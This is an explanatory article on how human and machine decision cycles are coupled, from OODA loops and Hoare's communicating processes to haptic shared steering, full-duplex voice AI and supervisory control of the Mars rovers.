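# Tight and Loose Coupling of Human and Machine Decision Cycles

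## Two ways to join a human decision cycle to a machine's

A decision cycle is the repeated sequence of observing a situation, interpreting it, deciding what to do and acting. A human driver goes through this cycle, as does the software of a driverless car, which reads its cameras, locates the road and steers. When a person and a machine share a task, each has its own cycle, and the designer has to choose how to connect them.

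Under tight coupling, each party directly senses what the other does. An operator moves a joystick, a robot arm in another building copies the movement, and the operator watches the arm on a screen and corrects its course. Under loose coupling, the two cycles run in parallel and exchange occasional messages. The operator tells the arm to clear a table, does something else, and reads a report later. The choice affects how much delay the pair can tolerate, how long either side sits idle, and what happens to the work when the connection drops.

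### Boyd's loop, and one for machines

The cycle has several names. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026) notes, in its account of how companies mix human and AI decisions, that roboticists call it sense-plan-act and engineers of self-adapting software call it monitor-analyse-plan-execute. Military writers mostly use the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed from studying fighter combat in Korea and Vietnam. Boyd wanted pilots and commanders to get inside an opponent's cycle, so that the opponent would always be reacting to a situation that had already changed.

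Boyd wrote most about the orient stage, where a person combines new information with experience, culture and inherited traits to form a picture of what is going on. In the diagram of the loop, every stage feeds back to observing, and acting feeds back only to observing. The results of an action can therefore influence the next decision only after someone has noticed and made sense of them.

Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, repeat a common complaint that the OODA loop, as a model of command, leaves out the delays in a real system and so makes speed look like the whole aim. Brehmer's later version, the Dynamic OODA loop, includes those delays.

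Boyd's loop describes people. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Leslie Blaha, in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, gave the machine its own loop with the same four stages. The machine observes through sensors and data feeds, at a speed limited only by its hardware and bandwidth. It acts mostly on itself, by changing what lies between the incoming data and the display, though a robot or vehicle also acts on the physical world. The loops differ most in orienting, where the machine has a chip architecture in place of genetic heritage, an operating system in place of cultural traditions, and algorithms, learned parameters and databases in place of previous experience. Blaha would also add models of the human user, so that the machine can predict what the user is about to do or is failing to notice.

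Some of these pairings are strained (an operating system is not much like a culture), but the scheme depends little on them. It does require both parties to have an observing stage and an acting stage, because those are where one cycle can connect to the other.

### Concurrent processes and integrated loops

Blaha describes two ways to join a human decision cycle to a machine's. In the "concurrent processes" arrangement, the person and the machine each run a full cycle at the same time and influence each other by sending messages. Blaha thinks most human-machine teams fit this description, and lists seven features that qualify them. The person and the machine run as independent processes. They have at least one common goal, and they share some tasks and divide others according to skills and resources. They communicate over noisy channels, share no memory or processing resources, and handle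 information in different languages.

The receiver then treats a message from its partner as one of many streams of outside information, and deals with it the next time it returns to the observing stage. Blaha distinguishes the lag between sending and receiving a message from the lag between receiving it and working it into a decision. A fast network shortens only the first. An operator's correction may reach a robot arm's computer in a millisecond, but if the computer reads its messages only after finishing each movement, the correction goes unread until the movement is over.

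This arrangement lets each party work asynchronously, at its own pace, but a party that needs an answer stalls until the other replies. Blaha mentions drones in contested airspace as a case where the parties may have to work separately for some time.

In the "integrated" arrangement, the output of one party's acting stage is the input to the other's observing stage. Blaha considers this essential when a person knows the world only through the machine, as satellite controllers and network defenders do. They have no independent view to check the screen against, so Blaha wants the machine to show its decisions as well as its actions. Automation researchers call this transparency, and machine learning researchers call it explainability.

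In this kind of integration, the person and the machine still interpret and decide separately, and each can misinterpret what the other has just done. For example, an operator may push the joystick sideways to avoid a cable that the arm's software has not detected. The software receives the push but not the reason for it. Blaha's models of the user are meant to supply some of this missing information.

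Integrated loops also depend on both parties being available. If either drops out, the joint activity ends unless the designer has given them a way to fall back on concurrent work.

Blaha offers this as a conceptual vocabulary and reports no experiment comparing the two arrangements. They are also less distinct than the diagrams suggest. A message in the concurrent arrangement also enters through the observing stage, and integrated partners still run their cycles concurrently. The arrangements differ in how directly and completely one party's actions make up what the other observes, which can vary by degree.

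"Tight" and "loose" coupling have another meaning in the study of organisations. The sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects many others, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Karl Weick's "loosely coupled" organisations have parts that keep their autonomy while still depending on one another, which Weick (1988) illustrates with schools and colleges in *Loose Coupling*. Neither Perrow nor Weick is describing whether one party's act is what another party senses.

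### Coupling, delay and synchrony

Coupling, delay and synchrony are separate properties, though arguments about human-machine control often confuse them. Coupling is which information passes between the human and the machine, delay is how late it arrives, and synchrony is whether either must wait for the other to act. A loop can therefore be tightly coupled but slow, or loosely coupled but involve a lot of waiting.

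A single robot arm can illustrate all eight combinations. Under tight coupling, the operator steers the arm with a joystick while watching a camera feed. Under loose coupling, the operator sends written goals and the arm's software plans the movements. A short delay means a round-trip time of a small fraction of a second, and a long delay means several seconds.

| Coupling | Delay | Does anyone wait? | The arm at work |
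|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | Short | No | The arm follows the joystick continuously and the operator corrects it in mid-movement. |
| Tight | Short | Yes | Each push moves the arm one step, and the controls lock until the operator has checked the picture. |
| Tight | Long | No | The operator keeps steering while watching a picture that is seconds old. |
| Tight | Long | Yes | The operator makes a small movement, holds still until its result appears, then moves again. |
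| Loose | Short | No | The arm sorts samples; new instructions arrive at once, and it reads them between samples. |
| Loose | Short | Yes | The arm asks "keep or discard?" at each sample. The question appears at once, but the arm idles while the operator thinks. |
| Loose | Long | No | The arm works down a list and takes in new instructions whenever they come. |
| Loose | Long | Yes | The arm sends a question and stands idle for the whole round trip, plus the time the operator takes to answer. |

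People tend to overlook the case in the sixth row. The link is almost instantaneous and the parties exchange only a few words, yet the arm may be idle for most of the day, and a faster network would not change that.

Recent work on robots controlled by large AI models separates delay from synchrony fairly clearly, although both parties are machines, a robot and a model that computes its movements. The model takes one observation and returns a "chunk", a short sequence of future actions. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) uses *d* for the total delay, in frames, from when the camera captures an image to when the resulting command is sent. In synchronous execution, the robot plays *s* frames of a chunk, then idles or repeats its last action for *d* frames while it waits for the next chunk. It therefore spends *d*/(*s* + *d*) of its time waiting, which is a fifth if it plays 20 frames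 and the delay is 5. In asynchronous execution, the controller requests the next chunk before the current one runs out, so the robot doesn't have to stop, even though the delay is still 5 frames.

When the robot works asynchronously, it acts on older information. In *VLASH* (2025), a chunk of *K* actions that the model planned for the interval from *t* to *t* + *K* actually runs from *t* + Δ to *t* + Δ + *K*, where Δ is the lag. By then the arm has moved and the scene has changed, so the motion can become jerky and unstable. The robot may also still have to wait. In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026), a robot gets its actions from a remote server, and the delay is the sum of the observation's trip to the server, the model's computing time and the action's trip back. If this delay outlasts the robot's supply of actions, the robot pauses.

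Designers of distributed software made a similar distinction much earlier. In 2003 *The Many Faces of Publish/Subscribe*, by Eugster, Felber and colleagues, identified three ways in which two programs can be independent: they need not know each other's identity, they need not be running at the same time, and neither need block while the other works. Ordinary systems can have one kind of independence without another. A message queue lets the sender shut down before the receiver starts up, but a receiver still blocks while pulling from the queue. With an asynchronous remote call neither program blocks, yet both must be running. Independence in time, as the paper uses the term, concerns whether both partners must be present, not delay. Blaha's integrated loops lack this independence when the activity ends because a partner has gone.

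### Teams as communicating processes

A process algebra can describe more exactly who waits for whom. It is a formal notation for processes that run at the same time and affect each other only by passing messages. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teams with Process Algebras* (Blaha, Jasper and Cottam, 2017) proposes describing human-machine teams this way because a person and a computer share a goal and a means of communicating but not memory. It sets out to list the possible team structures, including strictly serial, parallel and cascade-like ones.

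The slides for Blaha's 2018 talk, *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Decision Making*, show three simple structures. In sequential composition, the human (H) and machine (M) take turns, written M → H → M, as in a power-grid control station or a vending machine. In input/output composition, one party's output is the other's input, in one direction only, and the receiver waits for it. A thermostat takes a setting from a person (H → M), and a fire alarm sends a signal to one (M → H). In merge composition, written H || M, both parties start and run together, and what the system does depends on combining their contributions. Examples include film recommenders and pinball machines.

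The definition of input/output composition includes both coupling and waiting, which shows how easily the two ideas are confused. Coupling doesn't require waiting. For example, a fire alarm feeds directly into what a person observes, even though the person goes about other things until it rings.

The notation behind this work comes from *Communicating Sequential Processes* (Hoare, 1978), which proposes a small programming language whose processes can run in parallel but share no variables. A process sends with an exclamation mark, so `arm!approval` means "send an approval to the arm", and receives with a question mark, so `arm?report` means "receive a report from the arm". Each exchange happens only when both sides are ready. Whichever is ready first waits for the other, and if the other has already terminated, the command fails.

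That rule makes it easy to write a team that never starts. Suppose that an operator will approve a movement only after seeing the arm's report, and that the arm will report only after getting approval:

```
operator ::  arm?report;
             arm!approval
arm      ::  operator?approval;
             operator!report
```

The operator's process starts at line one, where it waits for the arm's report, and cannot send its approval on line two until that report arrives. The arm's process starts at line three, where it waits for the approval, and cannot send its report on line four until the approval arrives. Both processes therefore wait forever. Hoare calls this deadlock, in which a group of processes all try to communicate but no sending command among them matches a receiving one. Both instructions look sensible when read alone. Swapping lines three and four fixes the fault because the arm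 then reports first.

A buffer, which stores messages until the receiver takes them, removes many such waits. Hoare writes one with room for ten items. If *in* counts the items that have entered and *out* counts those that have left, the buffer keeps 0 ≤ *out* ≤ *in* ≤ *out* + 10. The sender waits only when the buffer is full (*in* = *out* + 10), and the receiver waits only when it is empty (*in* = *out*). Otherwise, each can run at its own pace.

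But a buffer would not fix the four lines above, because both parties are waiting to receive and neither has sent anything. It would help if both began by sending, because it would store their messages and let them go on to read them, instead of leaving each waiting for the other to listen. A designer therefore has to check the order of the messages to know whether a buffer would resolve a mutual wait.

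Hoare decided against making buffers automatic, partly because they were less realistic to build between separate processors and partly because a programmer who wants one can easily write it. Hoare conceded that one could equally argue for automatic buffers, since a pair of buffered messages can produce synchronisation when needed. The decision matters for human-machine teams because Blaha's concurrent arrangement assumes some kind of inbox, where messages wait until the receiver next observes. In Hoare's language, somebody has to design that inbox as an extra process and choose its size.

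An unread message can also stay unread forever. In one of Hoare's examples, a process's only job is to send a stop signal to a second process. On each pass through its loop, the second process may either accept the signal or add one to a counter and repeat. If the system running the program always selects counting, the signal is never accepted. Hoare calls such a system unfair but does not think the language should forbid it. He holds that programmers must prove, without assuming fairness, that their programs will end. Similarly, the designer of an arm that checks for a halt command "when convenient" needs a reason to believe that a convenient moment will come.

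### Where there is no loop to join

The discussion so far assumes that there are loops, but *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that most AI decision systems now in use have none. The argument depends on the difference between a control loop and an information loop. In a control loop, information travels from sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to actuators, so the path returns to where it began. In an information loop, as when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", a person only receives news and usually isn't expected to act on it.

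A system that scores loan applications, for example, gathers information from many places and produces a verdict that is not routinely sent back to them. An employee who reviews the verdict is checking the output of a mostly one-way process. Wilson and colleagues think that describing this check as a "human in the loop" provides more reassurance than is justified, and they call the practice "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones.

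They do accept the picture in two cases. One is remote manipulation, for which they use a 1978 diagram by Thomas Sheridan and colleagues that shows a person controlling an undersea machine through its sensors and motors. The other is interactive machine learning, where people's feedback changes a model and they then judge its new outputs. They add that this loop is part of training and that nobody designed it for oversight.

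The objection holds for one-off verdicts but doesn't rule out the loop in general. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also rejects the idea of the human as a "static checkpoint", but it responds by building the loop around the task. It starts with the example of a technician regulating an industrial oven, and supposes that a machine could run the same loop. The oven's heat depends on the last adjustment, and the next adjustment depends on the heat. There is no comparable feedback between one loan application and the next, at least not soon enough to help the employee checking them.

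Safety analysts also still use the paired loops. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) builds on OODA² diagrams, in which a person and an autonomous system each follow a loop, possibly at very different rates, and share information. The paper uses these diagrams to look for failures where the loops meet, because an operator's intent and a machine's goals can conflict there.

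A workable test is whether an action changes what one of the parties will observe next, soon enough for that party to respond. A robot arm, a spacecraft, a drone and a car all pass this test. So does an AI coding agent, which edits a program, runs it and reads the errors. How the designer connects the agent to the person who gave it the task determines whether that person is part of the loop or only receives the finished program.

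## The case for tight coupling

The main argument for tight coupling, which is older than the personal computer, is that people often find out what they want from a machine only while working with it. If they must write out a complete request and then wait for the result, they can't change course along the way.

### Licklider's close partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) called for "very close coupling" between people and computers so that the machine could help to form a problem as well as solve it. At the time, a user worked out a problem in full, took it to a programmer and came back later for the answer. The program had to cover every alternative in advance, and if an unforeseen one came up, the computation stopped until somebody extended the program. Licklider accepted this for problems that a user can think through beforehand. But he thought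 many problems are easier to solve by trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in the reasoning as they arise, and that some cannot be formulated without a computer's help.

Licklider also wanted computers to help with decisions that cannot wait, and imagined a commander directing a battle with the computing methods of the time. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The battle is over by the time it prints 20 feet of numbers, which yield a tactic that needs further simulation.

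Licklider's evidence was a personal work diary from 1957. Licklider spent about 85 per cent of the time recorded as thinking on getting into a position to think, mostly by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case, it took several hours of calculation to put six speech experiments into comparable form and only seconds to compare them. Licklider admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. The diary is also more direct evidence for handing clerical work to machines than for tight coupling, since a computer could plot graphs overnight. The link between the two is Licklider's remark that these chores come in unforeseen and constantly changing sequences, so nobody can list them all in advance.

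A computer in 1960 was far too fast and expensive to sit idle while one person thought. Licklider's answer was time-sharing, in which the computer serves other users while one of them studies a graph. He imagined a network of "thinking centers", with the cost split among everyone connected. Time-sharing lets each user get a prompt reply without the expense of a computer that sits idle while they think.

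Language was another obstacle. People tell one another the goal and how to recognise success, but computers had to be told each step. Licklider hoped that computers would learn to accept goals, which would make the partnership easier but would also let a person hand over a goal and leave the computer to pursue it alone. He expected that machines might eventually do most thinking without people, and defended close partnership for the period before that, which might last "10 or 500" years.

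### Direct manipulation against software agents

By the 1990s users had computers that responded immediately, and researchers disagreed about whether people should keep controlling everything themselves. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated this at two conferences.

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. It describes software in which the user points at visible objects, makes quick, small, reversible changes and sees each result within 100 milliseconds. Shneiderman's example was FilmFinder, which shows films as dots arranged by year and popularity. Dragging a slider removes the films that are too long, and once fewer than 25 remain, their titles appear. Users can easily undo a wrong move by dragging the slider back, which encourages them to explore.

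Shneiderman's group used similar software to plot 4,700 young offenders by age and days spent waiting for a treatment plan. Odd lines appeared, and the group suspected a bug. Clicking on the dots showed that the police had brought these people in on the same day, in the same county, on the same drug charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that a person spots at a glance. Shneiderman's larger argument was that people who can see and predict the effects of their actions feel in control and will take responsibility for what they do.

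Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted people to delegate more. Maes's "software agents" learn a user's interests, make suggestions unprompted and keep running while the user does something else. One of them, Kasbah, would try to sell its owner's second-hand CD for $12, accept as little as $9, and hold out until near the end of two months. Maes thought that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, that most new users had no training, and that overloaded people always end up delegating. Maes would not want to repair a car engine even with a perfect interface for doing it. Delegating the repair meant learning less about engines and giving up control over the details, and Maes accepted both.

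Both sides made concessions. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, since users still need a good interface and a way to bypass the agent. Maes had also chosen tasks where mistakes would do little harm, because an agent that is always right would be very hard to build. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" to adaptive software, provided that it stays out of sight and the visible behaviour remains predictable. A car engine, for example, adjusts its own fuel mixture, but the driver still knows what the accelerator will do. Shneiderman warned that pilots and reactor operators who cannot predict an automatic system are likely to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped.

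The debate rested on demonstrations and examples, and in his closing remarks Shneiderman called for tests with real users on realistic tasks. Maes thought they disagreed partly because he had mostly studied professionals with well-organised data, while she had studied casual users of a disorderly web. If she was right, the debate makes a good case for tight coupling where a person can see most of the relevant material at once, and a weaker one elsewhere.

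### Two pairs of hands on one wheel

FilmFinder has no preferred film, so it cannot conflict with its user's choice. A car's steering software does compute a preferred path, and the driver may want a different one. Haptic shared control keeps the driver and the software tightly coupled even when their paths differ. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) defines it as an arrangement in which the person and the automation both exert forces on one control, such as a steering wheel, and the position of that control directly steers the vehicle.

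The software first works out the best steering angle from the state of the road, and then converts the gap between that angle and the current one into a force. The simplest version behaves like a spring:

*F* = *K*(*x*<sub>opt</sub> − *x*)

Here *x* is the wheel's current angle, *x*<sub>opt</sub> is the angle the software has computed, and *K* is the stiffness of the spring. If *K* is zero, the driver has full manual control. If *K* is so large that nobody can overpower it, the car steers itself. In between, drivers feel in their hands which way the automation is steering, and can give way, resist or push harder in the same direction. Abbink and colleagues call this stiffness the level of haptic authority. It can change during a drive, for example by rising as the car nears the edge of its lane.

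Abbink and colleagues want the person to stay in control, to receive continuous feedback about what the automation can do, to interact with it continuously, and to perform better or work less hard as a result. They consider haptic shared control a promising way to meet all four aims. They describe a 2005 experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which drivers with a guiding wheel followed their lane at least 30 per cent better and needed about 29 per cent less visual attention. But when the experimenters put obstacles in the middle of the lane, drivers with guidance hit more of them than drivers without it, because the wheel pulled them back towards the path they needed to leave.

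Abbink's group at Delft tried to fix this by making the wheel less stiff around any steering angle that would lead into an obstacle. In very urgent cases the stiffness became negative, so the wheel pushed away from the collision course in whichever direction the driver chose. In a driving simulator, this reduced crashes compared with manual steering, and drivers responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner. Both designs were tightly coupled, but the first pushed the driver firmly towards the wrong place, which shows that tight coupling passes on the automation's mistakes as promptly as its help.

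Most of these studies compared shared control with manual driving rather than full automation, and often assumed the automation was perfect. Abbink and colleagues expected that drivers who feel the automation working would keep their skills and catch its errors more easily, but said nobody had yet proved it. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications* still describes smoothly combining human and machine skills at this level as a challenge.

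### Conversation in slices of 200 milliseconds

In *Interaction Models*, a May 2026 announcement, the start-up Thinking Machines Lab applies the case for tight coupling to general-purpose AI. AI labs put great value on models that work alone, but the company contends that in most real work, people cannot state all their requirements at the start and walk away, and need to clarify and object as the work takes shape. It thinks people increasingly get "pushed out" because "the interface has no room for them", even where they are still needed.

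As evidence, Thinking Machines quotes a leading lab's description of the lab's own model. Some people who used the model interactively found it too slow and got less value from it, while long autonomous runs showed its coding ability better. Thinking Machines blames the interface, but a supporter of delegation could cite the same passage as a reason to let the model work alone.

Most voice systems take turns with the user. A separate component detects when the user has finished speaking and only then passes the speech to the model, which takes in nothing new while it replies unless the user interrupts. Such a system cannot follow an instruction like "interrupt when I say something wrong". The model TML-Interaction-Small instead alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and generating 200 milliseconds of output, which can be silence. Because the input never stops,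 the model can speak over the user, translate as they talk or count their push-ups aloud.

A model that must respond every 200 milliseconds has no time for long reasoning, so it sends harder tasks, along with the whole conversation, to a second model that works in the background. The first model keeps talking and brings in the results at a suitable moment. The person is tightly coupled to the fast model, while the slower reasoning is only loosely coupled to the conversation.

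In the company's own tests, the model took 0.40 seconds to begin its turn, compared with 0.57 seconds for Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-live and 1.18 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 on its lowest reasoning setting. On a test of interruptions, murmurs of agreement and background speech, the model scored 77.8, and its best rival scored 54.3. On a harder test of reasoning and following instructions in conversation, it scored 43.4 per cent, behind GPT-realtime-2.0 on its highest setting, which scored 48.5 per cent. These tests measure timing and the quality of replies, but they don't test the company's central claim that people do better work when the machine stops taking turns.

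The company acknowledges several limits in its announcement. Long sessions accumulate more sound and video than the model can easily handle, and a poor connection makes the experience much worse. The company's larger models are too slow to run this way, whereas in Licklider's time the problem was that computers were too fast for their human partners.

Other researchers have measured the trade-off between speed and quality. *D2 (2026)* converts turn-based speech models into full-duplex ones, which listen and speak at once, and varies the length of the slices. With one underlying model, lengthening the slices from 80 to 1,040 milliseconds raised the delay from 0.52 to 1.38 seconds and the quality score from 4.56 to 4.84 out of 5. *DuplexOmni (2026)* also separates a fast conversational layer from a slower thinking layer. Substituting a weaker thinking layer barely changed its interaction score,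 from 72.6 to 72.1 per cent, but cut its audio reasoning score from 77.2 to 50.3 per cent, which suggests that how smoothly a machine converses is a poor guide to how well it reasons.

In *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, Goedecke notes that full-duplex speech was not new, and credits the company mainly with adding video and building a much larger model. Goedecke also notices uncomfortable half-second lags in the demonstration, and wonders whether the fast model would hand over the right tasks or keep retracting what it had just said as better answers arrived.

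Larger companies soon offered similar products. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the turn-based voice mode in ChatGPT, which had 150 million weekly users, with a full-duplex model called GPT-Live, as Gizchina reported in *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026). GPT-Live can also pass deeper reasoning to other models, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Google's Gemini 4 Live followed in December with a reported response time of 0.39 seconds, and a preview feature lets it watch a video feed and speak first when something important changes, according to InfoCity's *Google выпустила сверхбыстрые ИИ-модели Gemini 4 Live и Live Translate* (2026). Thinking Machines has meanwhile released models of a different kind, such as November's Inkling 2 Small, which does not handle audio and was trained on hundreds of thousands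 of long coding tasks, as The Tribune reported in *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

Outside tests have so far concentrated on openly available models. *DuplexLedger (2026)* compares five, and *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem (2026)* has three talk to themselves and one another. Neither includes TML-Interaction-Small. The second study found that a model's performance depends on its partner's behaviour and on the task. The company's test of interruptions used recorded speech, which cannot react to the model, so the test leaves out how the person in a tightly coupled pair responds to the model.

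### What the argument needs

The case for tight coupling depends on goals emerging during the work. Licklider granted that someone who can think a problem through in advance doesn't need a close partnership with a machine. Such problems may become more common as machines get better at carrying out stated goals.

The case for tight coupling also requires that small errors be easy to correct early. FilmFinder meets this condition because its sliders respond in a tenth of a second and every action is reversible. In a car at speed, there is less time to correct an error, and a collision cannot be undone. On a slow link, the operator may see an error only after it has grown.

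Finally, the person has to stay aware of what is happening. Tight coupling keeps information flowing to the driver's hands or the listener's ears, but the person must still notice it, understand it and be ready to act on it.

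## The case for loose coupling

A person who steers a machine directly has to see each result in time to correct it, but results from a machine on the Moon or Mars arrive too late. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed that a computer near the machine should make the quick corrections while a person on Earth sets goals and checks results. They called this supervisory control. Its defenders also argue that people cannot steer many machines at once, and that they react too slowly for some work even when the machine is nearby.

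### A computer at the far end

Ferrell and Sheridan accepted that tight coupling works best over short distances. Laboratories already handled radioactive material with mechanical arms that copied the operator's movements and passed resistance back to the operator's hands. But when there is a delay, operators tend to move and then wait to see the result, so every command adds a round trip of waiting. A signal's round trip to the Moon averages 2.6 seconds, and a job that takes 20 commands involves 52 seconds of waiting. For Mars, Ferrell and Sheridan gave a minimum of 188 seconds, but that is roughly the time a signal takes to travel one way. Twenty round trips would take more than two hours.

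The aim was for each command to achieve more. The remote computer would read the arm's sensors and make simple, routine decisions, such as when to stop closing the fingers. The operator would send a series of subgoals, adjust the machine's settings and, if necessary, guide the arm directly. Only goals and reports would have to pass between the operator and the remote computer.

Good subgoals also save the machine much computation. Suppose it has to move block A on a 10 × 10 grid, and block B is in the way. The jaws can be open or closed, and the jaws and both blocks can each be in any of 100 positions, so there are 2 × 100 × 100 × 100, or 2 million, possible states. If the operator says "move B aside" and then "move A", each search involves only the jaws and one block, or 20,000 states. A person can easily see that B is in the way, so giving these instructions takes the operator little effort.

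Ferrell and Sheridan's laboratory also developed a command language, Mantran, for giving such instructions. An operator could tell the hand to move in a given direction until it touched something or had gone a set distance, and specify what it should do next in each case. The operator could combine these steps into larger commands. Some goals are easier to point at than to describe, so Ferrell and Sheridan imagined mixing words with gestures, as in "GET (that object)".

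They expected direct control to remain fastest at short delays and people to rely more on the machine as the delay grew. They did not expect people to hand over everything, because if nobody could define the task in detail beforehand, a fully independent machine would need the same goals and abilities as its supervisor.

Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into five tasks: planning what the machine should do, instructing it, monitoring its progress, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the result before planning again. These tasks form a slow decision cycle around the machine's fast one. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) identifies such jobs in chemical plants, nuclear power stations, aircraft and hospital patient monitoring. It notes that these jobs can require people to absorb a lot of information quickly and draw complex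 inferences from it, so supervising is not necessarily easy.

### The first experiment

Simon McCandlish, a student of Sheridan's, tested the idea in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967). Operators watched a pair of jaws on a screen and used them to lift a block out of one hole and put it in another. Two knobs set the jaws' horizontal and vertical speed, and switches opened and closed them. The simulated block could tip over, bounce or break.

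Operators could also start three automatic routines. One grasped and lifted the block, one searched for the target hole by touch, and one lowered the block and released it. The operator still had to bring the jaws roughly into place. Two operators did the task both with no delay and with a 12.8-second delay between a command and its visible effect. The table gives their averages over 10 to 15 successful runs in each condition.

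| Operator | Delay (seconds) | Time by hand (seconds) | Time with all routines (seconds) | Commands by hand | Commands with all routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.B. | 0 | 90.4 | 139.5 | 20.0 | 18.7 |
| K.C. | 0 | 90.7 | 128.5 | 22.0 | 17.1 |
| D.B. | 12.8 | 210.2 | 207.3 | 30.3 | 20.5 |
| K.C. | 12.8 | 230.4 | 286.1 | 24.2 | 16.4 |

With no delay, the routines made the job about 50 per cent slower, and the added time irritated the operators. With the long delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third but did not consistently save time. McCandlish had expected them to, because fewer commands should mean fewer waits. The operators kept waiting, though with much less strain. Both said that the routines made the delayed task far easier, and D.B. objected to going back to manual control.

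The operators also did not fully trust the routines, and often asked for a picture while one was running just to check that it was working. With only two operators and one simple task, the experiment is better evidence that supervision reduces effort than that it saves time.

Other early tests were more favourable. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, found an advantage for supervisory control both with a 3-second delay and with none. A preliminary evaluation with the same title as Ferrell and Sheridan's paper, *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, also found that supervisory control shortened tasks, and that operators preferred it to manual control. Much of the difference between these results and McCandlish's may be due to the quality of the automatic routines, since McCandlish's were fairly crude.

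### One working day on Mars

Mars rovers are the fullest example of supervisory control. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way, according to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*. Mars's rotation also blocks a rover's view of Earth for about 12 hours a day, and rovers send most of their data through orbiters that pass overhead only a few times a day. As a result, operators and the rover usually complete one exchange a day.

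*Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes the planning cycle for the rover Curiosity, which begins with the downlink. The rover sends data to orbiters several times a day, but some of the data reach Earth too late for the next planning shift. The team calls the last transmission that will arrive in time the "decisional pass". If the planners need pictures of the ground ahead, the rover must take and send them by then. It must then stay where it is, or the pictures will show a place it has left.

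When the shift starts, the team checks the rover's condition and finds out which of the previous day's activities worked. Scientists and engineers then choose new activities, starting from an outline colleagues prepared up to a week ahead. They must fit these into the available time, energy and data capacity, with some margin in case an activity overruns. Engineers translate the plan into commands, which the team verifies and reviews.

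The last job is to arrange the uplink. For the newer rover Perseverance, the team writes a sheet that gives the exact time for sending each set of commands, as NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language* explains. An antenna on Earth must be pointing at Mars, and the signal must arrive just after the rover has woken and turned its own antenna towards Earth. The planners then end their shift. The rover receives its commands in the Martian morning and spends the day carrying them out.

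A sol, or Martian day, is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, so the rover's working day drifts in and out of step with the team's. Sometimes the rover's evening data arrive so late that the team could plan the next sol only by working through the night. The rover then gets a "restricted sol", on which it may do only things that won't invalidate the data the planners are waiting for, so it usually cannot drive. Gaines and colleagues interviewed 13 members of the operations team, who named restricted sols as a significant obstacle when the rover has far to travel. Loose coupling lets the rover do useful work between messages, but the planners' timetable still limits which work it can do.

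### What the rover may decide alone

For a long drive by Perseverance, people draw waypoints on a map made from orbit and mark areas that the rover must keep to or avoid. The rover's AutoNav software then uses its cameras to detect rocks and drops and find a path around them. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*, reported that the rover's software had assessed the ground for 88 per cent of the distance driven, compared with 7 per cent on earlier NASA missions. The rover once drove 699.9 metres over three sols without anyone on Earth confirming its position in between.

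The operators also set limits, and the software checks dozens of possible faults eight times a second while the rover is moving. In September 2022, Perseverance stopped on a sandy ripple because its wheels were slipping by 65.5 per cent, above the planners' limit of 60 per cent. They raised the limit and sent it forward, but it stopped again because the average slip was too high. The third attempt succeeded after they adjusted all the slip settings, and the whole episode took seven sols. Both times, the software stopped the rover and people then decided whether it was safe to continue.

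Since October 2023 an onboard planner has also rearranged the rover's schedule. If one activity finishes early, the next can start early, and if one fails, the rover does not waste energy heating equipment for later steps that depended on it. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this added nearly 800 metres of driving in about a year.

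On 2 February 2026 the rover took over another human job when it first pinpointed its own position in regular operations. Previously, small errors in its position estimate could add up to as much as 35 metres on a long drive, so it might stop early in case hazards were nearby. It then sent a panorama to Earth and waited, sometimes for more than a day, for people to work out where it was. Now it can match the panorama to an onboard map in about two minutes and find its position to within 25 centimetres, as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the rover, announced in *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

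AI has also begun to do some of the planning on Earth. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives in December 2025 for which Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints. The models analysed images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous route. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. According to NASA, Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

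The rover still chose its own path between the waypoints, so it shared the route-finding with the AI model, and people checked the plan. The drives show that an AI model can do this part of a supervisor's job, but not whether it chooses better routes than human planners or how much of their time it saves.

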